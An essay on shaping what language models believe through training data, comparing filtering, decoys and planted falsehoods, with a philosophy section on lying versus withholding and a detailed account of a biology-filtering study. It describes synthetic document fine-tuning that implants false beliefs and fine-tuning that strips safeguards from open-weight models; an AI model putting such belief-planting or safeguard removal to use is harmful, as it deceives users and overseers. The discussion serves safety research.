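# Withholding information versus implanting falsehoods in shaping what AI models believe

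## How can training data be used to control what a model believes?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns facts from its corpus, the body of text its developer trains it on, so whoever chooses that text has considerable control over what the model later treats as true.

Developers can use training data to keep a piece of knowledge from a model. The simplest way is to filter out documents or passages on the subject before training starts. They can also leave the subject in place and replace the important details with a decoy, a plausible false version that a non-expert would not notice. Or they can train the model on an outright falsehood, a claim stated as fact that contradicts well-established knowledge. Filtering leaves a gap in what the model knows, while decoys and outright falsehoods leave it with a false belief.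 Between people, this looks like the difference between keeping quiet and deceiving someone, but it is less obvious that the difference means the same thing for a language model.

### How a model picks up facts

Training starts with pretraining, the longest phase. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The next phase, called annealing or midtraining, is shorter and uses selected, higher-quality text. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of text chosen for a purpose, such as teaching it to hold a conversation.

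Training data is divided very unevenly among the stages of training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, documented a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data anyone can inspect. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining used 100 billion, and a further 50 to 100 billion got the models used to long documents. The developers then started turning the models into assistants. The boundaries between stages are a matter of convention. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final, narrower training.

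This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so a false sentence changes the parameters just as a true one does. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a study of how firmly models hold planted claims, cites earlier findings that when documents contradict each other, models adopt the claim that appears more often or the one from sources that look more trustworthy.

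In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) traced step by step how a model learns a single fact. They resumed the pretraining of partly trained models and, every 100 steps, inserted passages about invented things, such as a fictional government of Mars. Then they tracked the probability that the model gave to the key phrase in a test sentence. It jumped after each encounter and fell again as the model trained on other text. They measured retention by dividing the gain still present some steps after the last peak by the full gain at that peak, so 1 means the model kept the whole gain and 0 means it lost all of it. This fraction fell along a power law. Ten identical copies of a passage produced bigger jumps than ten paraphrases, but the model also forgot them faster, and by the end the two gains were about equal.

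A model learns a fact through many small gains, each of which partly fades. Chang and colleagues argue that models know rare facts poorly because too much of each gain fades before the next mention. If they are right, a few passages that slip through a filter may have very little lasting effect, and a developer who wants to implant a falsehood will need far more than one document.

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small models from scratch on biographies of made-up people. They tested each model on wordings it had not seen for that person, so that a right answer showed knowledge rather than memory of a sentence. The models first learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall. After a long stretch without progress, they learned who was born where. At the same point in training, they began to give confident wrong answers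 about people who were not in the training data. They were somewhat less confident about these people than about those in the training data, but their answers did not follow the overall averages, as an honest guess would.

Adding facts later was harder. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, while it learned the new facts slowly. I don't think this shows that fine-tuning generally can't change a model's beliefs, because the models were tiny and the facts were unconnected.

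Slocum and colleagues got a model more than a thousand times larger to adopt many false claims. For each claim, they fine-tuned the model on tens of thousands of varied documents that all presupposed the claim. This technique is called synthetic document fine-tuning because a language model writes the documents.

### What it means for a model to believe something

Here, a model believes a claim if it consistently answers and reasons in accordance with that claim, whether or not it is conscious. This definition follows an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief lets an observer predict its behaviour. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) also adopt this idea in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Some philosophers also require an internal structure that represents the claim. Smith and colleagues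 think such a structure might be enough for belief but is not required.

Repeating a claim is therefore weak evidence that a model believes it. A model that believes a certain liquid boils at 40 degrees should give that figure when asked, recommend cold storage when it writes a safety sheet, and keep to the figure when a user objects. Slocum and colleagues call this belief depth, and they measure how far a planted claim carries over to related tasks, whether it survives challenge, and whether the model represents it internally the way it represents ordinary knowledge.

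Does the notion earn its keep? Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a direct test. They put 16 different requests (probability estimates, yes-or-no decisions, bets) to each model about each of 500 cases in three fields, one of them screening patients for kidney disease. For every case they assumed a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and tied each yes-or-no decision *a* to it by a simple rule:

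$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \cdot \text{logit}(z)$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and α and β are constants fitted for each type of request *j*. The rule is deliberately rigid, because if *z* could relate to answers in any way, it could "explain" anything. Smolin and Wilder then estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, while those for weaker models were much less accurate. The test covers judgements about uncertain yes-or-no matters, which are quite different from knowledge of a recipe, but it suggests that the word "belief" fits the strongest models better than it fitted their predecessors. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of model honesty, reports a similar trend, with larger models giving more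 consistent answers across related questions, though it notes that attributing beliefs to models is still debated.

The main complication is that a model can hold a claim in one conversation and not in the next, which is why the definition says "consistently". When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to persuade the model otherwise. But when they gave it a far-fetched role, such as a secret agent guarding a bunker, it dropped the role almost as soon as they asked.

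### Compound K, three ways

Suppose an invented poison, compound K, is made in four steps. The third, slow cooling, determines whether the result is K or harmless sludge. A few hundred web pages describe the process, and a developer wants to make sure no one can get the instructions from its model.

| | Filtering | Decoy | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the developer does** | Removes every passage on K | Replaces K's steps with plausible wrong ones | Replaces the pages on K with documents stating that K cannot exist |
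| **What the model reads** | Chemistry without K | Chemistry, plus pages on K that prescribe rapid heating at step three | Chemistry, plus flat denials that K is possible |
| **What it does not read** | Anything about K | The true third step | The true steps, or any report of K |
| **What it answers when asked for the preparation** | That it does not know K, or a guess | The wrong steps, as fluently as any other recipe | That there is no such compound |

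The first column is the least tidy in practice. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology text by searching every document for suspicious terms and passing any document with two or more to a small classifier, a model that sorts texts into keep and discard. Any such filter makes mistakes. Unwanted passages also appear in otherwise harmless documents, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out, so discarding whole documents removes good text too.

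A gap in the training data also doesn't guarantee that the model will answer "I don't know." Zucchet and colleagues' results with unknown people suggest that a filtered model might well invent a preparation for K. To the user, that answer could look exactly like a decoy, although nobody wrote the invented recipe or meant the model to believe it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so someone who pastes in a page about K can get help with it.

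The decoy gives the model a belief about K that is consistent with the rest of what it knows about chemistry. It resembles what Slocum and colleagues call "subtle" false facts, technical claims that sound right until someone inspects them, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. Denying that K is possible is closer to their "egregious" category, which includes the claim that gravity obeys an inverse cube law. A model that has read widely in chemistry may be able to work out that K is possible.

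The match is rough, though. Slocum and colleagues sort claims by how plausible they are to begin with, and a decoy such as "Heat rapidly at step three" is stated as flatly as "K cannot exist". The two differ in how openly they contradict established knowledge.

### Why developers want ignorance or false belief

Developers usually withhold information to prevent misuse. A model that knows how to make a dangerous substance might tell someone, and training it to refuse does not remove the knowledge. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo existing safeguards that developers add after pretraining. If a model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning.

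Companies already act on this reasoning. According to its *gpt oss* model card, OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data for these open-weight models. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on the rest. The models' accuracy above chance on a test of harmful knowledge fell by a third, and they kept their useful abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities but warns of its cost and errors.

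Some researchers want to do more than leave text out of the training data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on filtered text and periodically adjusted their parameters to make them worse at predicting the unwanted material, using medical text as a harmless stand-in. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to bring such a model up to the level of an unfiltered one as was needed after filtering alone. This method still withholds information rather than implanting falsehoods. The argument for implanting a falsehood is that an attacker who finds the model ignorant will look elsewhere, whereas one who gets a convincing wrong recipe may waste time on it. That argument is plausible but needs to be tested.

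Researchers have a different reason to implant false beliefs. Anyone building a detector for deception in AI systems needs examples in which a model says one thing and believes another, so they must know what it believes. Smith and colleagues hoped that planting a belief would be a shortcut, but they largely gave up that hope because a researcher still has to check that the belief took hold, using the same methods as for any other belief. They still consider the technique useful. The stakes are also considerably lower in research, because the falsehood can be about something harmless and the public may never use the model.

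### Two kinds of trust

"Trust" can mean two things in this debate, and arguments go wrong when they slide from one to the other.

Trust, like belief, is a matter of how the model behaves. A model trusts its data to the extent that it treats its training text as reliable evidence, and it trusts its developer to the extent that it acts as if what the developer tells it is true. A developer may one day need a model to accept a sincere statement, such as that a situation is real and not a test. If the developer has planted decoys about K, and a later model is trained on news stories about this, that model might come to doubt what it has read about K, or about chemistry, or anything its developer says. Telling the model that its training data were filtered or falsified, which is called disclosure, could either contain this doubt or spread it.

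The other is how far people can trust the model's answers. If a nurse asks whether K could have formed by accident in a warehouse, the filtered model can't tell her, and at worst it guesses. The model with the decoy may rule out the conditions that produce K, and the model trained on the denial will tell her that there is no such poison. Neither of the last two models is lying, since each reports what it believes, but an honest model can still be dangerous to rely on if someone has deliberately made it wrong.

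A developer can preserve one kind of trust without the other. It could publish a list of its decoys, so that people know where not to rely on the model, without telling the model. It could also tell the model but not the public.

Two questions remain open. The first is whether planting a wrong step or denying that K exists is morally worse than leaving K out. Between people, lying (asserting something one believes to be false) and misleading (causing a false belief without lying) often seem worse than withholding information. The second is whether the methods affect trust differently, both the model's trust in its developer and people's trust in the model.

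## Do lying, misleading and withholding differ morally between people?

Ben is thinking of buying a flat in the block where his friend Anna lives. Anna knows that the roof failed an inspection in March and that every owner will soon have to pay towards a new one. She would like Ben as a neighbour, so she hopes he won't find out before he signs.

Suppose Ben asks Anna whether the building is in good condition. If she says "Yes, there's nothing wrong with it", she lies. If she says "They inspected the roof in March", she misleads him, because the statement is true but she expects him to conclude that the roof passed. If Ben never asks, and she talks about the view and the neighbours but leaves out the roof, she withholds what she knows.

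Ben gets the same bill each time. Philosophers disagree about whether Anna's choice of method makes a moral difference, and the dispute involves two separate questions: whether lying is worse than misleading, and whether deceiving someone by either means is worse than leaving them ignorant. A person can answer no to one and yes to the other.

### What counts as lying and deceiving

James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it.

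On this definition, whether a statement is a lie depends on whether the speaker believes it, not on whether it is true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner has lied, although he said something true and deceived nobody about where the man was. A statement can also be a lie even if nobody believes it.

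Neither Anna's remark about the inspection nor her silence is a lie, because she believes the remark and makes no statement by staying silent. But silence can count as a statement where people have settled in advance what it means. In a California case, a prospective juror was convicted of perjury after he stayed silent and kept his hand down in response to questions, which legally counted as answering no.

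Some philosophers think the traditional definition of lying is too narrow because it requires an intention to deceive. A student who tells the dean "I did not cheat" when both of them know that he did has no hope of being believed, yet he seems to be lying. Jennifer Saul, a philosopher of language, therefore drops the intention to deceive. She requires instead that speakers believe they are in a setting where saying something amounts to guaranteeing that it is true. Other writers count withholding information as lying if the purpose is to deceive, which nearly erases the difference between lying and deceiving.

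People also use the word "lie" more broadly than the traditional definition does. In *Can a Question Be a Lie?*, Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) found that people consider a question a lie if it presupposes something the speaker believes to be false and wants to convey. By that standard, Anna could lie by asking, "Did you know that the roof passed its inspection?"

These disputes don't affect the clear cases. Carson argues in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* that all reasonable definitions agree on two points. First, a lie requires an insincere statement. "They inspected the roof in March" is sincere, so it can't be a lie. Second, a person lies if they say something false, believe it to be false, intend to deceive, and speak in a context that assures the listener of its truth. "There's nothing wrong with it" meets all of these conditions.

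Deceiving, unlike lying, has to succeed. Anna hasn't deceived Ben until he has a false belief. The traditional definition of deceiving is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false, and it doesn't require a statement. Someone who packs a suitcase so that a watching thief will think the house is about to be empty deceives the thief without asserting anything. (Some philosophers use "mislead" for causing false beliefs by accident as well. Here it means doing so on purpose.)

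Lying and deceiving also differ in who can be the target. On the traditional definition, a liar must be addressing someone they believe to be a person capable of understanding the statement, so nobody can lie to a goldfish, a dog or a robot. Deceiving requires only a target that can have beliefs, which may include dogs and infants.

Mahon also requires the deceiver to work through evidence. If a surgeon operates on a man's brain and the man wakes up believing that there are vampires in England, the surgeon has wronged him but hasn't deceived him. But if an author tries to convince the man by writing a book that claims to prove there are vampires, and he reads it and believes it, the author has deceived him.

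### Is it deception to leave someone ignorant?

In "The Intent to Deceive" (1977), Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan used the word "deception" for far more than causing false beliefs. In positive deception, someone gains a false belief or keeps one they already have. In negative deception, someone loses a true belief or fails to gain one. The deceiver can cause any of these four outcomes or let it happen, which makes eight kinds of deception.

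Anna could commit most of them. Her remark about March gives Ben a new false belief. If he arrives thinking the roof is sound and she doesn't correct him, she allows a false belief to continue. If she takes the notice about repairs off the hallway wall before he visits, she prevents him from gaining a true belief. And if he has never thought about the roof and she doesn't bring it up, she allows him to go on without a true belief.

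It is debatable whether negative deception is deception at all. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mahon sets out the objection that ignorance and error are different states. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia hasn't made a mistake, but someone who thinks it is Riga has. His example is the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, in which a company erases its clients' memories of past relationships. This makes the clients ignorant of part of their lives but doesn't deceive them. Augustine and Aquinas also declined to call hiding the truth deception, as Chisholm and Feehan acknowledged.

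The objection seems right about the word "deceive". If Ben has no view about the roof, it is strange to say that Anna has deceived him about it. But this doesn't make her silence morally acceptable. Chisholm and Feehan said that they were not concerned with ethics, yet they ranked the eight kinds by how bad each is in itself. They ranked letting someone go on without a true belief as the least bad, but still bad. A person can reject their vocabulary and accept that ranking, although part of it may rest on the much disputed difference between doing harm and allowing it.

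### Does keeping a secret need a justification?

Most people think it's generally fine to keep a secret and generally wrong to lie. In *Secrets vs. Lies*, Mahon accepts that lying is worse but thinks philosophers have described the difference incorrectly.

He first ranks seven kinds of act by how much information the speaker shares, from most to least: candour, non-acknowledgement, informativeness, reticence, secrecy, deception and lying. The ranking relies on Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which people normally give as much information as the exchange requires and no more.

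Anna is informative if she tells Ben about the roof. She is candid if she also tells him about her quarrel with her sister, which he doesn't need to know about. It is non-acknowledgement if they both know about the roof, each knows that the other knows, and they talk about the view instead. She is reticent if she doesn't mention her blood pressure, which has no bearing on the flat. She keeps a secret if she doesn't mention the roof while believing that he doesn't know about it and that it is relevant to their discussion.

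Relevance therefore separates a secret from reticence. Mahon gives the example of a passenger who has an inoperable tumour. She is being reticent if she doesn't mention it to the stranger in the next seat, even if the stranger is curious, but she may well be keeping a secret if she doesn't tell her son. Nobody can keep a secret by accident on this definition, because the speaker has to believe that the information is relevant.

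Mahon then names four views about how secrets compare with lies:

| View | Keeping a secret | Lying |
|---|---|---|
| **DEFAULT** | Permissible, unless something makes it wrong | Wrong, unless something justifies or outweighs it |
| **STRICT** | Permissible, unless something makes it wrong | Always wrong |
| **HARSH** | Wrong, unless something justifies or outweighs it, but less wrong than lying | Wrong, unless something justifies or outweighs it |
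| **VERY STRICT** | Wrong, unless something justifies or outweighs it | Always wrong |

"Justifies or outweighs" covers two possibilities that philosophers distinguish. An act is prima facie wrong if a good enough reason can remove its wrongness altogether. It is pro tanto wrong if its wrongness always counts for something, even when other reasons are stronger. If lying is prima facie wrong, someone who lies to save a life has done nothing wrong, whereas if it is pro tanto wrong, they have chosen the lesser of two wrongs and still have something to regret.

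Mahon finds DEFAULT in most moral philosophy. Sissela Bok stated it as the view that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does. Mahon thinks that people who judge acts only by their results can accept DEFAULT as a rule of thumb, because keeping secrets generally turns out better than telling everyone everything. Kant held STRICT, and Mahon argues for HARSH.

Mahon's argument starts with two friends at a conference in New York who are discussing how to spend a free afternoon. One knows about a new gallery that the other would enjoy and doesn't mention it. Mahon thinks this is wrong, unless there is some reason for it, because the friend who kept quiet would want to hear about the gallery if the positions were reversed. She treats her friend as less deserving of the information than she is, for no better reason than that she is herself. He doesn't think the missed visit makes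 her silence wrong. If she had overheard a stranger discussing the same question and hadn't interrupted, the stranger would have missed just as much, but it's not clear that she would have acted wrongly.

Many secrets are harmless, and Mahon's examples include surprise parties, secret ballots and anonymous peer review. But he argues that each has a justification, such as privacy or the guest of honor's enjoyment. He concludes that secrets need a justification, even if nearly all of them have one.

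This is less persuasive for people whose interests openly conflict. A buyer who doesn't reveal the most he would pay is withholding something highly relevant, and he would like to know the lowest price the seller would take. Mahon can say that the customs of bargaining justify the buyer's silence, while a defender of DEFAULT can say that it needs no justification. Since Mahon allows that the required justification may be extremely weak, the two views will often agree about what to do and differ only over who has to give a reason.

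Anna's silence is also wrong on both DEFAULT and HARSH. On DEFAULT, someone has to explain why it is wrong, which is easy because Ben is a friend and is about to lose a lot of money. On HARSH, Anna has to justify her silence, and wanting a pleasant neighbour isn't a good enough reason. Mahon's reasoning is limited, though, because he defines a secret as something that one party to an exchange keeps from another. He doesn't deny that people can keep secrets outside an exchange, but his case about the stranger suggests that his argument is much weaker there.

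### Is lying worse than misleading?

People who prefer the remark about March to the flat denial usually argue that Ben contributes to his own mistake. Anna told him only that there was an inspection. He drew his own conclusion, and he could have asked how it went.

Saul rejects this argument in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). In one of her cases, a man wants to kill a dinner guest who has a severe peanut allergy, so he cooks with peanut oil. When she asks whether he has put any peanuts in the food, he truthfully says he hasn't. It would be absurd to think he has behaved better than if he had lied, or that the guest shares the blame for drawing a reasonable conclusion. Saul finds no moral difference between lying and misleading as acts. She thinks people confuse judgements about the act with judgements about character. Someone who takes care to avoid a lie may be showing a scruple,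 and observers give the act credit for it. In the peanut case the scruple is worthless, so misleading the guest no longer seems better than lying to her.

One case can't show that the difference never matters, since murder is so bad that it may obscure a smaller wrong. But the case does show that avoiding a lie isn't enough to make a deception meaningfully better. Lycan similarly concludes in *The morality of deception* that there are no good arguments for thinking a lie is worse than a deception by implication when other things are equal.

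Rees (2014), in *Better lie!*, reverses the usual argument, arguing that misleading is generally worse than lying because it exploits a greater trust. A liar needs the listener only to understand and accept what the liar says, while a misleader also needs the listener to work out what the speaker must have meant. Listeners do this because they assume the speaker is trying to help. Ben reasons that Anna wouldn't have mentioned the inspection unless it answered his question, and she uses this cooperation against him.

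In *Speech Matters* (2014), Seana Shiffrin argues that lying is wrong in a special way. People can't see into each other's minds, and sincere assertion is the most precise way they have to show one another what they think. A liar abuses it by presenting something as her belief when it isn't. This is wrong whether or not anyone believes the lie, which explains why the student who lies to an unpersuaded dean has still done something wrong. An account based only on false beliefs can't easily explain that. Anna's remark about March leaves sincere assertion intact in one respect, since Ben can still rely on the literal content of what she says.

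That point is worth something, but perhaps not much to Ben, who wanted to know whether the roof was sound and had little use for the date of an inspection. Shiffrin's argument shows that lying involves a wrong that misleading need not. But a lie isn't necessarily worse overall, because a misleading remark may do just as much harm and may take advantage of the listener in the way Rees describes.

In *To Lie or to Mislead?* (2021), Felix Timmermann and Emanuel Viebahn take a position between these. They think the real difference is that a liar commits herself to something she believes to be false, while a misleader avoids doing so. If Anna told Ben "There's nothing wrong with it," he can hold her to that when the bill arrives. If she mentioned only the inspection, she can protest that she never told him it went well. Timmermann and Viebahn argue that this difference sometimes makes lying worse,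 sometimes makes it better and sometimes doesn't matter. Lying could be worse because Anna gives her word and breaks it, but misleading could be worse because she avoids giving her word so that she has an excuse later.

Alex Barber thinks the whole debate has used the wrong categories. In *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* (2020), he argues that philosophers have overlooked dishonest speech, a moral category wider than lying. On his view, a speaker can be dishonest without saying anything false, so the truth of Anna's remark does nothing to clear her of dishonesty.

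These arguments support the claim that lying and misleading use different features of communication and that this difference can matter morally in a particular case, but they don't support a general rule that lying is worse. Timmermann and Viebahn's view fits this conclusion best because it explains why the difference could matter in other cases even though it doesn't matter in Saul's murder case.

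### Do lies do more damage to trust?

Part of this dispute is empirical. Wiegmann and Engelmann, in *Is lying morally different from misleading?*, gave 761 participants ten pairs of cases, in which the speaker lied in one case and misled in the other. In one pair, Dennis is looking forward to a party and doesn't want an annoying friend, Rebecca, to come. When she asks whether he is going, he either says that he isn't or says, truthfully, that he has to work, and either way she wrongly concludes that he won't be there.

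The researchers used both separate evaluation, in which participants judge one version alone, and joint evaluation, in which they compare the two. Joint evaluation is more likely to reveal a principle against lying, since the lie is the obvious difference between the versions. On the whole, participants judged lying and misleading to be morally on a par. They also expected the two to have similar consequences for future trust and drew similar conclusions about the speaker's character.

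The participants' preferences differed from their moral judgements. When Wiegmann and Engelmann asked participants which kind of deception they would choose if they had to deceive someone, a clear majority chose misleading. Perhaps people value the excuse that misleading leaves them, or find it less unpleasant to do. Either would explain the preference without making misleading any better for the victim.

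The findings count against the claim that ordinary morality firmly treats lying as worse than misleading. They can't show that the two are morally equal, because most people could be wrong about that. The participants were also predicting what would happen to trust, not reacting to having just discovered that a friend had deceived them.

An argument from medical ethics supports the opposite conclusion about trust. It compares a community in which people lie whenever it suits them with one in which people never lie but constantly evade, distract and equivocate. Everyone has to stay on guard in both, but in the second community, someone who keeps asking direct questions and accepts only direct answers will eventually learn something reliable. This doesn't work in the first community, because any answer may be a lie.

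The difference between lying and misleading could matter a great deal to a patient. Suppose a dying man asks whether his illness is terminal, and his doctor cheerfully replies that many people with similar conditions have recovered completely. The statement is true but meant to mislead. If the patient knows that doctors never lie, he can ask, "But am I going to recover?" The doctor then has to tell him or visibly avoid the question. If doctors do lie, asking again doesn't help, because the patient can't rely on the answer.

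There may also be a psychological reason to observe the distinction, even if the philosophical arguments for it fail. Many doctors feel that telling a lie crosses a line, and teaching them that this feeling is irrational could weaken other scruples worth keeping.

The experiment and the medical argument are compatible because they concern different moments. The participants considered how much anyone would trust a speaker after a known deception, while the medical argument's comparison of communities concerns how well people can protect themselves beforehand. Ben might trust Anna equally little after a lie or a misleading remark, but still have had a better chance of not being fooled by the remark, because he could have asked what the inspection found.

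How much better misleading is than lying depends on two conditions that often fail. Speakers who mislead must reliably avoid lying, but in practice they usually lie when they need to. Listeners must also realise there is something to ask, and a frightened patient who has just heard good news probably won't ask the doctor more questions. So the argument gives a reason to keep a general rule against lying, especially in a profession, but only a weak reason to excuse anyone who misleads.

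Motive may affect trust more than either method does. In the *Prosocial Lies* (2014) experiments, participants experienced or observed deception and then made decisions in a trust game, in which a player gains by trusting another only if the other reciprocates. Lies told to help the other person increased trust, even among observers. When the researchers held intentions constant, deception itself had no effect on trusting behaviour. This partly supports Saul's suspicion that observers mostly judge the person. But these results don't show that a kind doctor can lie safely, because a patient deciding about treatment needs accurate information, however good the doctor's intentions are.

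### Is deceiving worse than not revealing?

Lycan argues that there is a large and principled break between actively lying or misleading and merely not revealing something one knows. He rejects the common way of talking about lying, misleading, concealing, withholding and a mere lack of transparency as though they became gradually less deceptive and less objectionable along a single scale. He accepts that silence can deceive in some contexts and can be wrong in others without deceiving anyone.

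This is plausible partly because a false belief takes the place of the true one and discourages the listener from looking for it. If Ben knows that he has no information about the roof, he can hire a surveyor, but if he believes that the roof passed, he has a reason not to.

Don Fallis gives the most direct argument against treating this distinction as morally important. As Mahon describes it, Fallis agrees that only causing a false belief is deception, but says that leaving someone ignorant is arguably as bad, because both manipulate what a person knows, and thereby how she behaves, and both leave her in a worse position to judge than she could have been in. If Ben would certainly have walked away if he had heard about the roof, Anna controls his decision just as surely by keeping quiet as by lying.

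Mahon objects that the argument would make the airline passenger as blameworthy for not telling a stranger about her tumour as for not telling her children. This objection works against treating all cases of intentionally keeping someone ignorant alike. It is weaker against a version of Fallis's view limited to information that the other person needs and has some claim to. That version still covers Anna's silence about the roof.

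Whether silence deceives also depends on what people can expect to be told. The philosopher Thomas Nagel points out that ordinary reticence isn't dishonest, because everyone knows the conventions behind it. Nobody assumes that an acquaintance has voiced every thought. But suppose a doctor receives a patient's positive test for a serious disease and says nothing about it at the next appointment. The patient can reasonably assume that a doctor would have mentioned such a result, so the silence leads the patient to believe, falsely, that there wasn't one.

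Fallis (2018), in *Lying and omissions*, argues that such deceptive omissions can be as common, as misleading and as dangerous as outright lies. They include half-truths, which deceive through what the speaker leaves out of an otherwise true account. Not speaking can even be a lie where people can interpret the silence as communication, as in the juror's case.

None of this removes Lycan's break between deceiving and not revealing, though the break leaves open which side a given silence falls on. Withholding isn't always better than deceiving, since hiding a fatal risk is plainly worse than lying about a birthday present. The arguments support only the claim that, when the stakes and the motive are the same, giving someone a false belief adds a wrong that leaving them ignorant doesn't, because it also misdirects their own efforts to find out the truth.

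Anna's case shows that much can depend on how someone keeps quiet. If she and Ben go through the flat's pros and cons together, and he can reasonably assume that a friend would mention a failing roof, her silence implies that there is no such problem. But she could say, "I can't talk about the state of the building, so get a surveyor before you sign." She would still be keeping the secret, and might still owe him a reason, but he would know that she was withholding something.

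## What does a model not know after a subject is filtered out?

Anna can keep Ben from learning about the roof by not mentioning it. Keeping a language model from learning about a subject is harder, because the subject may come up in millions of documents that nobody at the developer has read. Several companies say they filter their training data, but when O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such statements in 2025, they found no precise details of what the companies removed, how they removed it or how well the filters worked. The researchers documented all three for their own models in *Deep Ignorance*.

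### From a keyword list to a trained model

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that knew ordinary biology but not the specialist knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. Their stand-in for the dangerous material was published research in fields such as virology that is related to such weapons but harmless in itself.

The researchers began with 15,231 papers on the stand-in topics and had a language model extract the technical terms from each. In a second pass, the model discarded terms unrelated to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. A program then flagged every document in the corpus that contained at least two of them.

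A keyword list can't distinguish a virology paper from a news story that mentions a virus, so a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. It processed long documents in chunks and rejected the whole document if any chunk scored above a threshold.

The two main versions of the filter differ only in whether they use the classifier in annealing. The strong filter never uses it and removes every document the keyword list flags, which came to 8.42 per cent of documents in pretraining and 9.36 per cent in annealing. The weak filter does the same in pretraining, but in annealing it uses the classifier to restore some of the flagged documents, so it removed only 4.96 per cent there.

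Both versions remove a lot of harmless text. In a test on labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98 per cent of the target papers, but around half of what it flagged was harmless. Mentions of the Covid-19 pandemic caused many of the mistakes. Even with the classifier, the weak filter removed a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short and a news report on oil prices. O'Brien and colleagues accepted such losses because they would rather remove too much than miss something.

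They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on the unfiltered corpus and others on filtered versions. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in annealing. The filtered corpora were smaller, so the models trained on them saw some documents twice to reach the same total. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation.

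### What the filtered models lost

The main test had 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions on the stand-in topics. A model can do well on it without knowing any biology, since always choosing the longest option gets 46 per cent right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore showed three other language models the options without the questions and discarded the 405 questions that all three got right. The remaining 868 make up the robust set.

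Another version of the test presents each answer option to the model separately. A program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusts for length, and takes the answer with the highest adjusted probability as the model's choice.

| Test (per cent correct) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robust multiple-choice set** | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 | 25 |
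| **Each answer scored separately** | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 25 |
| **General knowledge (MMLU, a broad academic test)** | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 | 25 |
| **Average of four general tests** | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 | – |

Filtering had no consistent effect on the general scores. On the robust set, the filtered models lost only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, but they lost nearly all of it when they couldn't compare the options. This suggests that some of their remaining success came from clues in the options.

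The filter might also have removed a lot of exam-style text, leaving the models bad at multiple-choice tests in general. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues further trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Both improved by about two points on the robust set, so the gap between them remained. The researchers concluded that the filtered model's low score was most likely due to "genuine ignorance".

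The scores also help to distinguish ignorance from false belief. Someone who has never heard of compound K will guess the right third step about one time in four. Someone who firmly believes the decoy will pick rapid heating whenever it is an option, and be wrong each time. A deceived model should therefore score well below 25 per cent on questions built around the decoy, whereas the filtered models scored close to 25 per cent.

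Chance-level accuracy doesn't show that a model is unsure, though. A model could give a confident but arbitrary answer to every question and still average 25 per cent. These tests counted right answers and always made the model choose one, with no "I don't know" option.

### Why the models can still use what they never learned

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert alone but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well.

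A model can draw on facts stored in its parameters or on text in its prompt. Filtering removed the documents that would have taught the model facts about one subject, but the other nine-tenths of the corpus still taught it to follow an argument, look up a detail in a passage and apply it to a question.

The filtered model also learned nothing in training that contradicts the supplied text, so the text can fill the gap in its knowledge. A false belief would compete with the text. A model trained on the decoy has learned that step three calls for rapid heating, so it might reject a page that prescribes slow cooling. Only an experiment can show whether it would follow the page or its training.

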